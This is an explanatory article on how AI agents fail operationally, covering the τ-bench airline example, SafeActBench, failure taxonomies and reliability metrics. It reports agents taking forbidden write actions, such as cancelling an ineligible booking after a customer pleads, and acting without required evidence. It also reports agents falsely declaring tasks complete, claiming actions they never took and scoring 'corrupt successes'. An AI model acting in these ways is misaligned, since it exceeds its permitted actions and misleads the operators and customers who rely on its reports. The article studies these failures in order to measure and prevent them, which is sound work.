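# Operational failures of AI agents and the use of stored procedures to prevent them

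## Agents, structured environments and procedural knowledge

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is over. Companies use such agents to serve customers, edit code, fill in web forms and update records in business software. Because an agent acts, it can fail in a way that a chatbot cannot. It may explain a rule correctly and then break it, or report a job as finished after skipping half of the steps. An operational failure is a failure in what the agent does or leaves undone, whether or not what it says is correct.

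People usually try to prevent agent failures with procedures, either by writing down the steps for the agent or by building checks into the software around it. Since about 2023, researchers have also had agents write down lessons from their own past runs and reuse them. Most of the careful tests of these methods date from 2026. They share a vocabulary, which the example of an airline's customer-service agent can illustrate.

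### The loop and its parts

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the model can request by name. When the model writes such a request (a tool call), the harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and the harness together, so the same model can score differently in different harnesses.

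A structured environment is a system with defined states, a fixed set of permitted actions and rules about when an agent may take each one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a well-known example, a simulated airline whose database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can access this database only through tools. Of its 13 tools, five read from the database (for instance, to look up a reservation), six write to it (for instance, to book or cancel), one does arithmetic and one hands the customer over to a human. Calls that change the database are known as write actions, and only these can do lasting damage.

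Each tool call takes a database state *s* and an action *a* and returns a new state *s′* and an observation *o*, or (*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *o*). The tools are deterministic Python code, so the same call in the same state always has the same effect. Variation between runs comes from the two language models, one acting as the agent and the other playing the customer from a short script that the agent never sees.

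The agent also receives a written policy, a few pages of plain English about what it may do and for whom. A run's trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations, in order. When the conversation ends, a program called a verifier compares the final database with the one that annotators worked out in advance, and checks that the agent's messages contained any figures the customer needed. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. This scoring is easy to run and objective, but it doesn't assess the steps the agent took. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could process a return without first getting the customer's explicit agreement, which the policy requires, and still score 1.

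### A booking that the agent may not cancel

Suppose a customer bought a basic economy ticket four days ago, without travel insurance, and wants to cancel because her plans have changed. Under the τ-bench airline policy, anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may always cancel, but economy and basic economy passengers may do so only if they have insurance that covers their reason. This customer meets none of these conditions. A competent agent asks for her user ID, reservation number and reason, looks up the reservation, and declines the request, leaving the database unchanged.

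If the agent tells the customer that a basic economy ticket can never be cancelled, even on the day of purchase, but leaves the booking alone, it has given a wrong answer. The booking is still in the right state, and another message can correct the mistake. Stating the rule correctly but then calling `cancel_reservation` after the customer pleads is an operational failure. She loses her reservation even though everything the agent told her about fares was true. An agent may also say it has booked a flight when it has not. Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database.

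The consequences of the forbidden cancellation depend a good deal on the tool. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) distinguish two kinds. A policy-permissive tool executes any well-formed call, including one that the policy forbids. The airline's `cancel_reservation` is policy-permissive because it may check that the reservation exists, but it does not check the fare. The written policy includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent". A self-enforcing tool checks the rule itself. In τ-bench's other domain, an online shop, the tool for exchanging goods looks up the order, and if the shop has not yet delivered it, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. The agent reads the error and can try something else.

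The permissive tool leaves the agent in a silent wrong state, which is a final state that is wrong although no error message appeared on the way. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that type commands into a terminal. A command with an invented option may stop with an error, which is the better outcome, or it may run and do something slightly different from what the agent intended, and later steps then build on the mistake.

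The same tool can enforce one rule and not another. The shop's exchange tool enforces the delivery rule, but its code doesn't check that the customer agreed to the exchange, so it is as permissive about confirmation as the airline's. Yao and colleagues deliberately left some restrictions out of the tools, reasoning that human staff have similar freedom.

Better models have not yet closed the gap between stating a rule and following it. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) gave agents computer tasks with invented and often counter-intuitive rules, which the agents had to learn from a video demonstration. Before its first action, each agent answered a multiple-choice question about the rule, in a separate branch of the conversation so that the answer could not help it later. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, answered 97.3% of these questions correctly but succeeded on only 57.7% of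 the matching runs. Some of the difference is unrelated to the rule, because many of the tasks have long workflows and a run can fail at another step. Answering a multiple-choice question is also easier than remembering the rule at the right moment. But since the agent misidentified the rule in fewer than 3% of cases, not knowing it can explain only a small part of the 42% of runs that failed.

### Facts, policy and procedure

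Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, including which steps to take, in which order, under which conditions and with which checks. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) distinguishes it from semantic memory, which holds facts, and episodic memory, which holds past events. For example, an agent may have stored the fact that a customer's ticket is basic economy and a record of refusing a similar request on Tuesday, but neither gives it a method for handling the next request.

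*PolicyBank* (2026) defines a policy as a function that determines which tool calls are permissible in a given state. This function can be used to check any proposed call, but it does not select the next one. In a workable procedure for a cancellation request, the agent might first get the user ID, the reservation number and the reason, then read the reservation before discussing what is possible. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent hands over to a human. Otherwise, it works out the hours since booking and checks the cabin and the insurance only if more than 24 have passed. If the customer qualifies, the agent describes the cancellation and waits for an explicit yes. It then cancels and reads the reservation again to confirm the change. Most of these steps follow from the airline's policy, but their order is partly a matter of good sense, and the policy does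 not require the final check.

Real policy documents mix policy and procedure. The airline's document lists what to collect from the customer (procedure) directly above the conditions for cancelling (policy). An agent can understand the policy fully and still not know which steps to take. The same document allows any passenger to change cabin by paying the difference, and allows business-class passengers to cancel at any time. Read literally, these rules would let our customer upgrade to business and then cancel, although that sequence appears nowhere in the document. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and failed the task as written but served the customer better, though the airline might have objected.

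Leung and colleagues argue that agents' failures on long tasks are mainly procedural. In the game Minecraft, a model may know what a diamond pickaxe is and still plan to "smelt diamond" when it should mine diamond ore. Their position paper advocates one remedy, an explicit graph of goals and prerequisites, and its main evidence comes from Minecraft, so the general claim needs support from elsewhere. Some comes from *𝜏³-Bench*, the 2026 edition of τ-bench, published by the customer-service company Sierra. Its banking tasks require an agent to find the relevant instructions among 698 documents and then carry them out. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time of release, solved about 25% of the tasks, and about 40% when the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed. Those documents contained procedures as well as facts, so the model failed most of the tasks even when it had the relevant procedures.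 Newer models may well do better.

### Before language models

The distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to act is much older than language models. Researchers built it into cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the fixed machinery of a mind. The two best known, ACT-R and Soar, keep facts in a declarative memory and skills in a procedural one. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) describes ACT-R's procedural memory as a set of production rules, if-then statements that specify how to reach a goal when some condition holds. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), so many architectures use rules for this purpose because a rule's conditions encode when an action is possible and its actions encode how to perform it. The architecture compares the conditions with working memory, its current picture of the situation, then selects one of the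 matching candidates and executes it.

In such a system, a rule cannot fire unless its conditions hold. A language model may make a forbidden cancellation call even when its instructions state when to cancel, because those instructions are only part of its input text. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, similarly argues that today's agents adopted the old vocabulary of memory types without the machinery that kept the types apart, so nothing prevents a lesson about how to act from overwriting a fact.

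Expert systems brought if-then rules into industry in the 1980s. One of the most successful was R1, later known as XCON, which configured VAX computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program took a customer's purchase order, worked out what was missing, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital's factories used R1 regularly from January 1980.

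The rules were hard to obtain because engineers had to draw them out of human specialists, who did not always agree on the best configuration. They were also hard to maintain. XCON started with about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it had become increasingly hard to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a rule language designed for easier maintenance.

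### Where an agent keeps a procedure

A current agent can store the procedure for handling a cancellation request in its model's weights, its instructions, an external memory or code.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, already contain many procedures, but nobody can open them and correct a single step. Yao and colleagues got some indication of how far these built-in procedures reach by deleting the policy document from the agent's instructions. The success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the online shop, presumably because the shop's rules are close to common sense. At the airline, which has odder rules about fares and baggage, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

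Instructions are easy to read and edit, and changes take effect at once, but the model may not follow them. They include skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task. In the experiments of *MetaAct* (2026), adding a rule to the agent's prompt left the number of violations largely unchanged, whereas blocking the offending actions reduced it to zero. The prompt result is more informative, because the same program blocked the actions and counted the violations, which made the zero almost guaranteed.

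An external memory is text or code that the harness stores outside the model's weights and gives back to the model on later tasks. After a run of refused cancellations, for example, an agent might store the advice to check for insurance before discussing refunds. Two early systems, both from 2023, were Reflexion, which stored written self-criticism, and Voyager, which stored small programs. This kind of memory could remove the labour that made XCON's rules so expensive, but it also removes the specialist who knew whether a rule was right. A written lesson is also only text in the prompt once the harness retrieves it, so the model can disregard it like any other instruction.

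Code is the strictest of the four. A function that looks up the reservation, applies the fare rule and then cancels will perform the steps in the right order every time the agent calls it. A program can also inspect each write action before the harness runs it. Both methods work only for rules that a program can decide from the available data, a limit that Reddy and colleagues acknowledge for their own checks. A program can easily count the hours since a booking, for example, but would have difficulty deciding whether a customer's bad back is a health reason under her insurance.

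### The test environments

A handful of simulated environments recur in the research:

- The τ-bench family covers customer service. The original has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, added 114 telecom tasks in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the customer can use tools as well as the agent. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with banking and voice calls.
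- AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code.
- WebArena consists of tasks in a web browser, and its verifier checks the records behind the page as well as the page itself.
- ALFWorld is a text-only house in which the agent does chores, such as cleaning a cup and putting it away.
- ScienceWorld is a text-only world for elementary-school science experiments.
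- WebShop is a mock online store where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.
- Terminal-Bench sets technical jobs on a command line, such as building the Linux operating system's kernel from source.

Scores from different editions of a benchmark are not always comparable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) points to flawed and ambiguous tasks in the original τ-bench. τ³-bench corrected many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, including some whose expected actions were wrong, so an agent that was marked as failing one of those in 2024 may have acted correctly.

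## Finding where a run went wrong

A verifier's score of 0 shows that a run ended in the wrong state, but not which step caused the error. Error messages often don't help either, since most failures on τ-bench's airline tasks don't produce any. Someone has to check that the task's expected state is correct, then read the trajectory to find the step.

### Reading a failed trajectory

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-pass procedure. In the first pass, annotators read each failed run step by step and marked every point where the agent failed to make progress, for example by breaking a policy rule or making an invalid tool call. In the second, they looked for the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent never recovered.

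The second pass is necessary because agents recover from many of their mistakes. The 44 runs by Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks, contained 295 failures. An earlier dataset listed one failure as the cause of a run going wrong, but the system had overcome it by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. *Aegis* (2025) likewise leaves out errors that an agent corrects, such as a mistyped command.

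The reader looks for the first action that departs from every valid path to the goal. If the agent returns to a valid path, the reader looks for the next departure. There is usually more than one valid path. For instance, an airline agent can ask for the customer's reason before or after looking up her reservation.

The next question is what happened to the fact that the agent needed. Suppose the airline agent has cancelled the four-day-old basic economy ticket, and the deciding fact was whether the customer had insurance that covered her reason. There are four possibilities:

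- The fact was missing. The reservation showed that she had insurance, but nothing in the database or the conversation established whether it covered her reason.
- The fact was available, but the agent never opened the reservation.
- The agent read the fact and ignored it. The reservation showed no insurance, and the agent cancelled anyway.
- The agent attached the fact to the wrong record. It opened another of her reservations, which did have insurance, and then cancelled this one.

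The final database is the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Forcing the agent to open the reservation would help if it had never read the record, but not if it had read the record and ignored it. Saying that the agent ignored the record is an inference, because a trajectory shows whether a fact was in the model's input but not whether the model used it. Sometimes the agent's own text makes the inference easier. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes runs in which GPT-5.4 identified a restriction and then rationalised going ahead, and others in which GPT-5 read a restriction and ignored it entirely. When a trajectory is consistent with several causes, it is better to say so than to guess. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) keeps an "unresolved" label for such cases.

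*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 1,430 runs in which agents mishandled tools or evidence. In 715 of them, agents failed to retrieve the evidence or attached it to the wrong entity or question. In 300, an agent ignored a relevant result or did not pass it on. These agents worked on questions in groups, so the proportions may be different for a single agent that updates records.

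Reading runs this way is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs. Their annotations were consistent, though. On 30 runs that three people annotated separately, the mean κ was 0.89, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. AgentRx is a program that automates part of the work. It derives checks from the tool descriptions, the policy and the run so far, and logs each violation with its evidence. For example, when an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, the program recounted them from the tool's output. A language model then uses the log to pick the critical step. On average, this method located the step 75% more accurately than earlier methods.

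### The main kinds of failure

Seven kinds of operational failure recur in the research. One run can contain several of them.

- An agent acts too early when it makes a change before establishing that the change is right. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) defines a premature purchase in WebShop as clicking "buy now" without having selected any required attribute.
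- It stops before investigating when it gives up while it could still find the information. In *AgentAbstain*, Kimi and Claude Sonnet treated a single "not found" result as final.
- It uses a wrong target or argument. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit a bibliography. It had read that the citation set was `cites_filtered_v3`, but it submitted `cset_filtered_61`.
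- It skips a step, such as getting the customer's explicit yes before a cancellation. A run that does this and still passes the verifier is called a corrupt success.
- It repeats itself in a loop. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes 10.4% of failures to agents that executed the same action more than three times.
- It leaves a workflow unfinished. In a smart-home case from Lin and colleagues, GLM-5.2 disabled a faulty air sensor, updated its maintenance record and set up a health watch. The system then rejected the last step, closing the maintenance request, because the agent had no credited reading of the safety interlock rules.
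- It falsely reports completion. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), the small model Qwen3-32B loaded the right skill, but the first step failed because a file was missing. It never tried the fallback steps in the skill, and by turn 10 it had marked the task as complete without producing a valid output.

The visible symptom of a failure can be misleading. In the smart-home case, the agent left the workflow unfinished because it had skipped a read, so telling it to finish its workflows would not have helped.

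Simple labels can also hide most of the detail. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each failed run in a set of simulated business workflows one dominant label, and almost 80% of failures went into a single broad category for tool usage. On average across models, 10.3% of failures were wrong changes to the records. Another 2.9% were runs in which the agent gathered the information but never made the change, compared with only 0.8% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

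### SafeActBench

The most detailed evidence on where agents fail comes from SafeActBench, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues published in October 2026. Its 656 simulated cases cover customer service, engineering, law and finance, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. The cases are divided into five types, called protocols, which range from judging an action to carrying out a branching workflow. The last two columns of the table below show success rates.

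| Protocol | Cases | What the agent must do | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Range across all ten pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static judgment | 86 | Allow, block or defer a proposed action | 97.7% | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigated non-action | 175 | Investigate fully, then change nothing | 63.4% | 34.3–72.6% |
| Single action | 131 | Establish the evidence, then take one correct action | 60.3% | 31.3–61.1% |
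| Linear workflow | 132 | Take two or more actions in a fixed order | 60.6% | 12.1–65.2% |
| Branching workflow | 132 | Take two or more actions in any order that respects their dependencies | 65.9% | 34.1–65.9% |

The agent sees the task and its tools. A hidden specification lists the facts *R*(*a*) that the agent must establish before each action *a*, and the scoring rule is strict:

Supported(*a*) ⇔ the agent has established every fact *r* in *R*(*a*) before it takes *a*.

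To apply the rule, a program without a language model keeps an Evidence Ledger, which links each fact the agent has observed to the call that returned it and the entity it describes. Reading an amount of $49.99 on charge C1 does not establish the amount of charge C2, even if that is also $49.99. The same applies to the results of actions, so an agent that refunds a charge and then notifies the customer must quote the number that this refund returned. Single-action cases require about 6.5 separate reads on average.

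Lin and colleagues tested each of five models in a harness associated with its model family and in a common harness built with the Inspect framework. They ran every case three times with each of the ten model-harness pairings. In the following table, "stopped too soon" is the share of non-action runs that ended with the investigation incomplete. "Acted too early" is the share of single-action runs with an attempted action in which the agent made the attempt before the evidence was complete. The last column covers single-action runs in which the agent waited for complete evidence and then acted.

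| Model and harness | All cases solved | Stopped too soon | Acted too early | Succeeded after complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 67.2% | 34.9% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 63.4% | 37.1% | 43.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 65.4% | 29.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 61.0% | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 63.0% | 35.4% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
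| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 57.5% | 25.7% | 39.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 66.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 63.9% | 28.0% | 37.0% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 37.7% | 62.9% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 41.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 93.2% |

On cases that called for a single action, Claude Opus 5 got the action right whenever it gathered all the required evidence first. Nearly all of its failures there came from acting before it had that evidence. In workflows, 12.1% to 80.3% of runs reached an action with a required fact still missing, and 9.8% to 33.3% carried out at least one action but failed the workflow as a whole, depending on the pairing and the type of workflow.

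Claude's scores of 97.7% and 60.3% come from different cases, so the difference between them does not cleanly measure the gap between judging actions and carrying them out. Lin and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, DeepSeek and GLM pairings faced the same 100 single-action cases in both forms. They judged 95% to 99% of the proposed actions correctly when they had all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the cases when they had to investigate and act. The second control supplied the proposed action in both forms, but in one of them the agent had to find the evidence before deciding. In that form, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was right 94.9% of the time, 5.1 points below its score when it was given the evidence.

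The second control scored only the decision, without requiring a complete investigation. Most of Claude's difficulty therefore seems to come from working out the action for itself and meeting the strict evidence rule. The results don't show how much each contributes.

Changing the harness can change how an agent fails without changing how often it fails. When GLM-5.2 moved from ZCode to Inspect, the share of runs on single-action cases in which it acted early fell from 66% to 29%, but the share in which it took no action rose from 1% to 37%. In a supplementary experiment, agents had to name their open questions and cite evidence for each action before submitting it. With this requirement, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex improved from 52.7% to 74.0% on single actions but dropped from 64.4% to 32.6% on branching workflows, and fewer of its runs finished.

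### When an unsupported action turns out to be right

One could object that an action is not a failure if it was in fact permitted. If the charge really was a duplicate, the customer wanted the refund, and the shop owed it, then nobody lost anything. This objection affects the main result, because every single-action case has a correct action, and an agent that acts too early may still have picked it.

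Lin and colleagues reply that a fact can be true in the environment even if the agent never established it. In their view, a correct outcome does not show that an action had support, and later actions that depend on an unsupported action can also lack support.

Their own experiments provide a stronger argument. In 43 single-action cases, they made one decisive record unavailable and tested three of the pairings. The agents acted less often than when the record was available, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record, so it had probably looked, found nothing and carried on. Explicitly warning the agents that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. An agent that acts without the record will sometimes act when the record would have shown that it shouldn't. In the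 22 cases that tested a record contradicting the action, the contradiction cut the rate of action by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points.

The reply is convincing for actions that are hard to reverse. But the early-action rates measure exposure to risk, and would greatly overstate how many customers lost money. The rates also depend on the list of required facts. Two annotators who reviewed a sample of cases agreed on whether a fact was necessary 93.4% of the time, which is good but leaves room for dispute. A few scored failures are fairly harmless. In one, Claude Opus 5 investigated fully and refunded nothing, but failed because it labelled its decision "block" where the answer key had "defer".

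### How errors compound

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the run, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step run succeeds about 37% of the time. To complete 90% of such runs, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps.

Real runs are often shorter than that. Among the 2,518 trajectories in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), those on Terminal-Bench averaged 33 steps, and the formula gives 72% for a run of that length. The longest trajectories had 200 steps, for which it gives 13%.

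The formula underestimates how often agents succeed if they notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate repairs half of its errors, its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 61%. The formula also underestimates success when errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in one out of every ten 100-step runs and none in the others. Its overall error rate is still 1%, but 90% of its runs contain no errors.

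However, the error rate may rise as a run goes on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and concludes that failure grows faster with run length than a constant error rate would predict. It suggests that an agent that has accepted a wrong intermediate result often can't detect it and go back, which one of the papers calls a "no-recovery bottleneck". In a 2025 study it cites, web agents' success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same tasks came after a long interaction history. The review is narrative, without a pre-registered search, and many of its figures come from older models.

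Length is also easy to confuse with difficulty, since hard tasks take more steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding trajectories, in which the usual link between longer runs and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. Gathering context and validating the result, which both take extra steps, were more typical of successful runs. Limiting the number of steps could therefore make an agent less reliable.

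### Drift from the usual path

Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 realistic tool-use tasks, provides data on whether errors cluster because 22 models each attempted the tasks three times. In 515 of the 2,286 model-task combinations, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. An analysis from February 2026 compared the successful and failed attempts within these combinations, holding the model and task constant.

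In this analysis, the usual path for a task is the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by the model's own family. A run's overlap with the usual path is the number of tools in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones, which corresponds to a chance of success about 5 percentage points higher. The difference is modest, and in about 40% of the combinations, successful runs were no closer to the usual path than failed ones.

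Off-path calls came in streaks. The baseline chance of an off-path call was 18.1%, and it rose by 22.7 percentage points if the previous call had been off the path. Successful and failed runs were statistically indistinguishable over the first half of their length and differed clearly only by the end. The analysis's interpretation is that runs drift gradually, because each off-path call changes the agent's context and makes another more likely.

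The streaks are good evidence that errors are not independent, but weaker evidence that one departure causes the next. An agent that needs three unusual calls to work around a missing file also produces a streak, and the effect was almost as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

The overlap measure also partly reflects whether a run succeeded. For a task that involved creating a GitHub milestone, the usual path included writing a file and declaring the task done. A run that never reaches those steps must have a lower overlap, and the difference will appear late. One run on this task seems to have failed because of a single wrong turn. It matched the successful run for five steps, switched to a different tool for fetching pages at the sixth, and made 32 more off-path calls without writing the file. The analysis includes the caveat that some unobserved feature of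 a run could produce both a higher overlap and success.

It also proposes a monitor that would restart the third of runs with the lowest overlap once they were 75% complete. It estimates that this would raise the success rate among those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. It calculated this gain without restarting any runs, by assuming that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. A working monitor would also have to detect when a run was three-quarters finished, and it would need earlier successes on the same task to define the path. Restarts can help only if the model can do the task, and in 65% of the combinations it failed all three attempts.

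### Why failure counts disagree

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, classified 310 runs on ITBench, where agents investigate faults in IT systems. They used MAST, a scheme of 14 failure modes developed for multi-agent systems. Gemini-3-Flash, which had by far the highest recall of the three models they tested (75.5%), averaged 2.6 failure modes per failed run, compared with 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B also lost track of the conversation history in 24% of its runs, while Gemini-3-Flash never did.

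A failure mode that is common in failed runs can be just as common in successful ones. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs repeated steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repetition in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An engineer would also check the same metric several times to see whether a service was recovering, so an agent that repeats a query isn't necessarily stuck.

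Incorrect verification, in which an agent declares success without adequate proof, looks more serious. It was 52% more frequent in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones, and Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure. Yet they list it as fatal in one passage and recoverable in another, and do the same with mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Part of the association is almost automatic, because when an agent reports a wrong diagnosis as confirmed, the run counts as both a failure and a case of incorrect verification, whatever caused the original mistake.

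In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues studied a much larger set of trajectories, around 10,000 from seven models on four benchmarks, including τ²-bench and ALFWorld. They sorted failures into three groups: planning and action, monitoring, and evaluation of the outcome. Each failure type corresponds to a skill the model lacks, such as tracking the state of the task or correcting itself.

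The two schemes classify the same behaviour differently. MAST groups stopping too soon with incorrect verification, whereas TRACE separates monitoring a run from evaluating its result, so TRACE would probably put an agent that quits halfway in a different group from one that finishes and misjudges its work. MAST treats loops and missed stopping points as faults in the system's design, so Sebin and colleagues recommend loop detectors and explicit stop conditions outside the model. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues attribute failures to the model's abilities and recommend training with feedback on each step. Counting failures won't settle which approach is better, because each scheme's categories already imply a remedy.

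Grouping failures by ability can at least give stable results. *TRACE* (2026), an unrelated training method with the same name, analysed an agent's failures ten times, and every analysis found weaknesses in reasoning about structured data, completing multi-step tasks and checking preconditions. But a method can give consistent results and still be wrong about the cause.

Which failures occur depends partly on the environment. Albayaydh and colleagues group failures into six clusters: faulty tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety and flawed measurement. But when Barke and colleagues examined 39 failed runs by GPT-4o in τ-bench's online shop, none had an invalid tool call as its critical failure. A third failed because the agent lacked complete information about what the user wanted.

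Agents in SafeActBench rarely got an individual action wrong once they had the evidence. In contrast, the web agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* completed only 36.4% of tasks even with an accurate plan, and 34% of their actions changed nothing on the page. The interface probably explains part of the difference. A refund tool has a name, a description and a few arguments, but on a web page the agent must first work out which of many elements performs the action.

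## Scoring reliability and procedure, not only outcomes

Reading failed trajectories helps an engineer repair an agent, but a company deciding whether to let customers use the agent also needs numbers. The usual measure is the share of tasks the agent completes in a single run. But an agent that handled a cancellation correctly today may get the same request wrong tomorrow, and a run can count as a success even if the agent broke a rule along the way.

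### Repeated attempts at the same task

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. pass@k comes from code generation, where tests can identify a working program and a failed attempt does little harm. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an airline can't make several attempts at cancelling a passenger's booking and keep the best one.

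To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the successes *c*. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* of the runs, and C(*c*, *k*) of them contain only successes. This gives two unbiased estimates:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If an agent solves a task in 16 of 20 runs, its estimated pass^4 on that task is 1,820/4,845, or 37.6%. Raising 80% to the fourth power gives 41.0%. This second method overestimates pass^4 on average because, as Milletarì and Kundu explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), it amounts to drawing the four runs with replacement, so one successful run can count several times.

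Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5 four times on each task in τ-bench's online shop. It succeeded in 79% of runs, solving 92% of the tasks at least once (pass@4) and 58% all four times (pass^4). GPT-5 therefore never solved 8% of the tasks and solved the remaining 34% on some attempts but not others. To average 79% overall, it must have succeeded in about 62% of its attempts at those remaining tasks.

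If GPT-5 had a 79% chance of solving each task, its pass^4 would be 0.79⁴, or 39%, and its pass@4 would be 99.8%. The real figures differ because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always solves half of the tasks and has a 58% chance of solving each of the others. Its average is still 79%, but its pass^4 is 56%, because the half it always solves contributes 50 points regardless of the number of trials. Raising the average success rate to the *k*th power can therefore understate pass^k but never overstate it, so testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

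Running the same tasks more often doesn't make up for having few of them. Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of an average success rate as *v*/*M* + *q*/(*nM*), where *M* is the number of tasks, *n* is the number of runs per task, *v* is the variance of the tasks' true success rates *p*, and *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Extra runs shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which would make many chance differences between models look real.

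### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Repeated runs do not show how an agent reached the right state. SafeActBench checks whether the agent had the evidence for each action. Procedure-Aware Evaluation (Cao et al., March 2026) also checks what the agent tells the customer.

The method sorts the agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and keeps them alongside the policy, the tool results and the conversation. A language model then judges this record using four integrity checks, each comparing two parts of it. The violations in the table are invented examples from the airline.

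| Check | What the judge compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions with the policy | The agent cancels an eligible booking without getting an explicit yes |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about rules with the policy | It tells the customer that basic economy tickets can never be cancelled |
| Execution consistency | Statements about actions with the actual tool calls | It says it has sent a travel voucher but never called the tool |
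| Data faithfulness | Statements about data with the tool results | It quotes a refund of $240 when the database shows $204 |

Each check gives the whole run a 1 or a 0. Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered her direct questions. The gated score is the original score multiplied by all six results, so a single violation reduces even a successful run's score to 0.

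Cao and colleagues applied this gate to three models on the original τ-bench, with four runs per task. The share of corrupt successes can be calculated from the drop in the success rate.

| Domain and model | Success rate, before and after the gate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4, before and after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
| Shop, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
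| Shop, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% → 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% → 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
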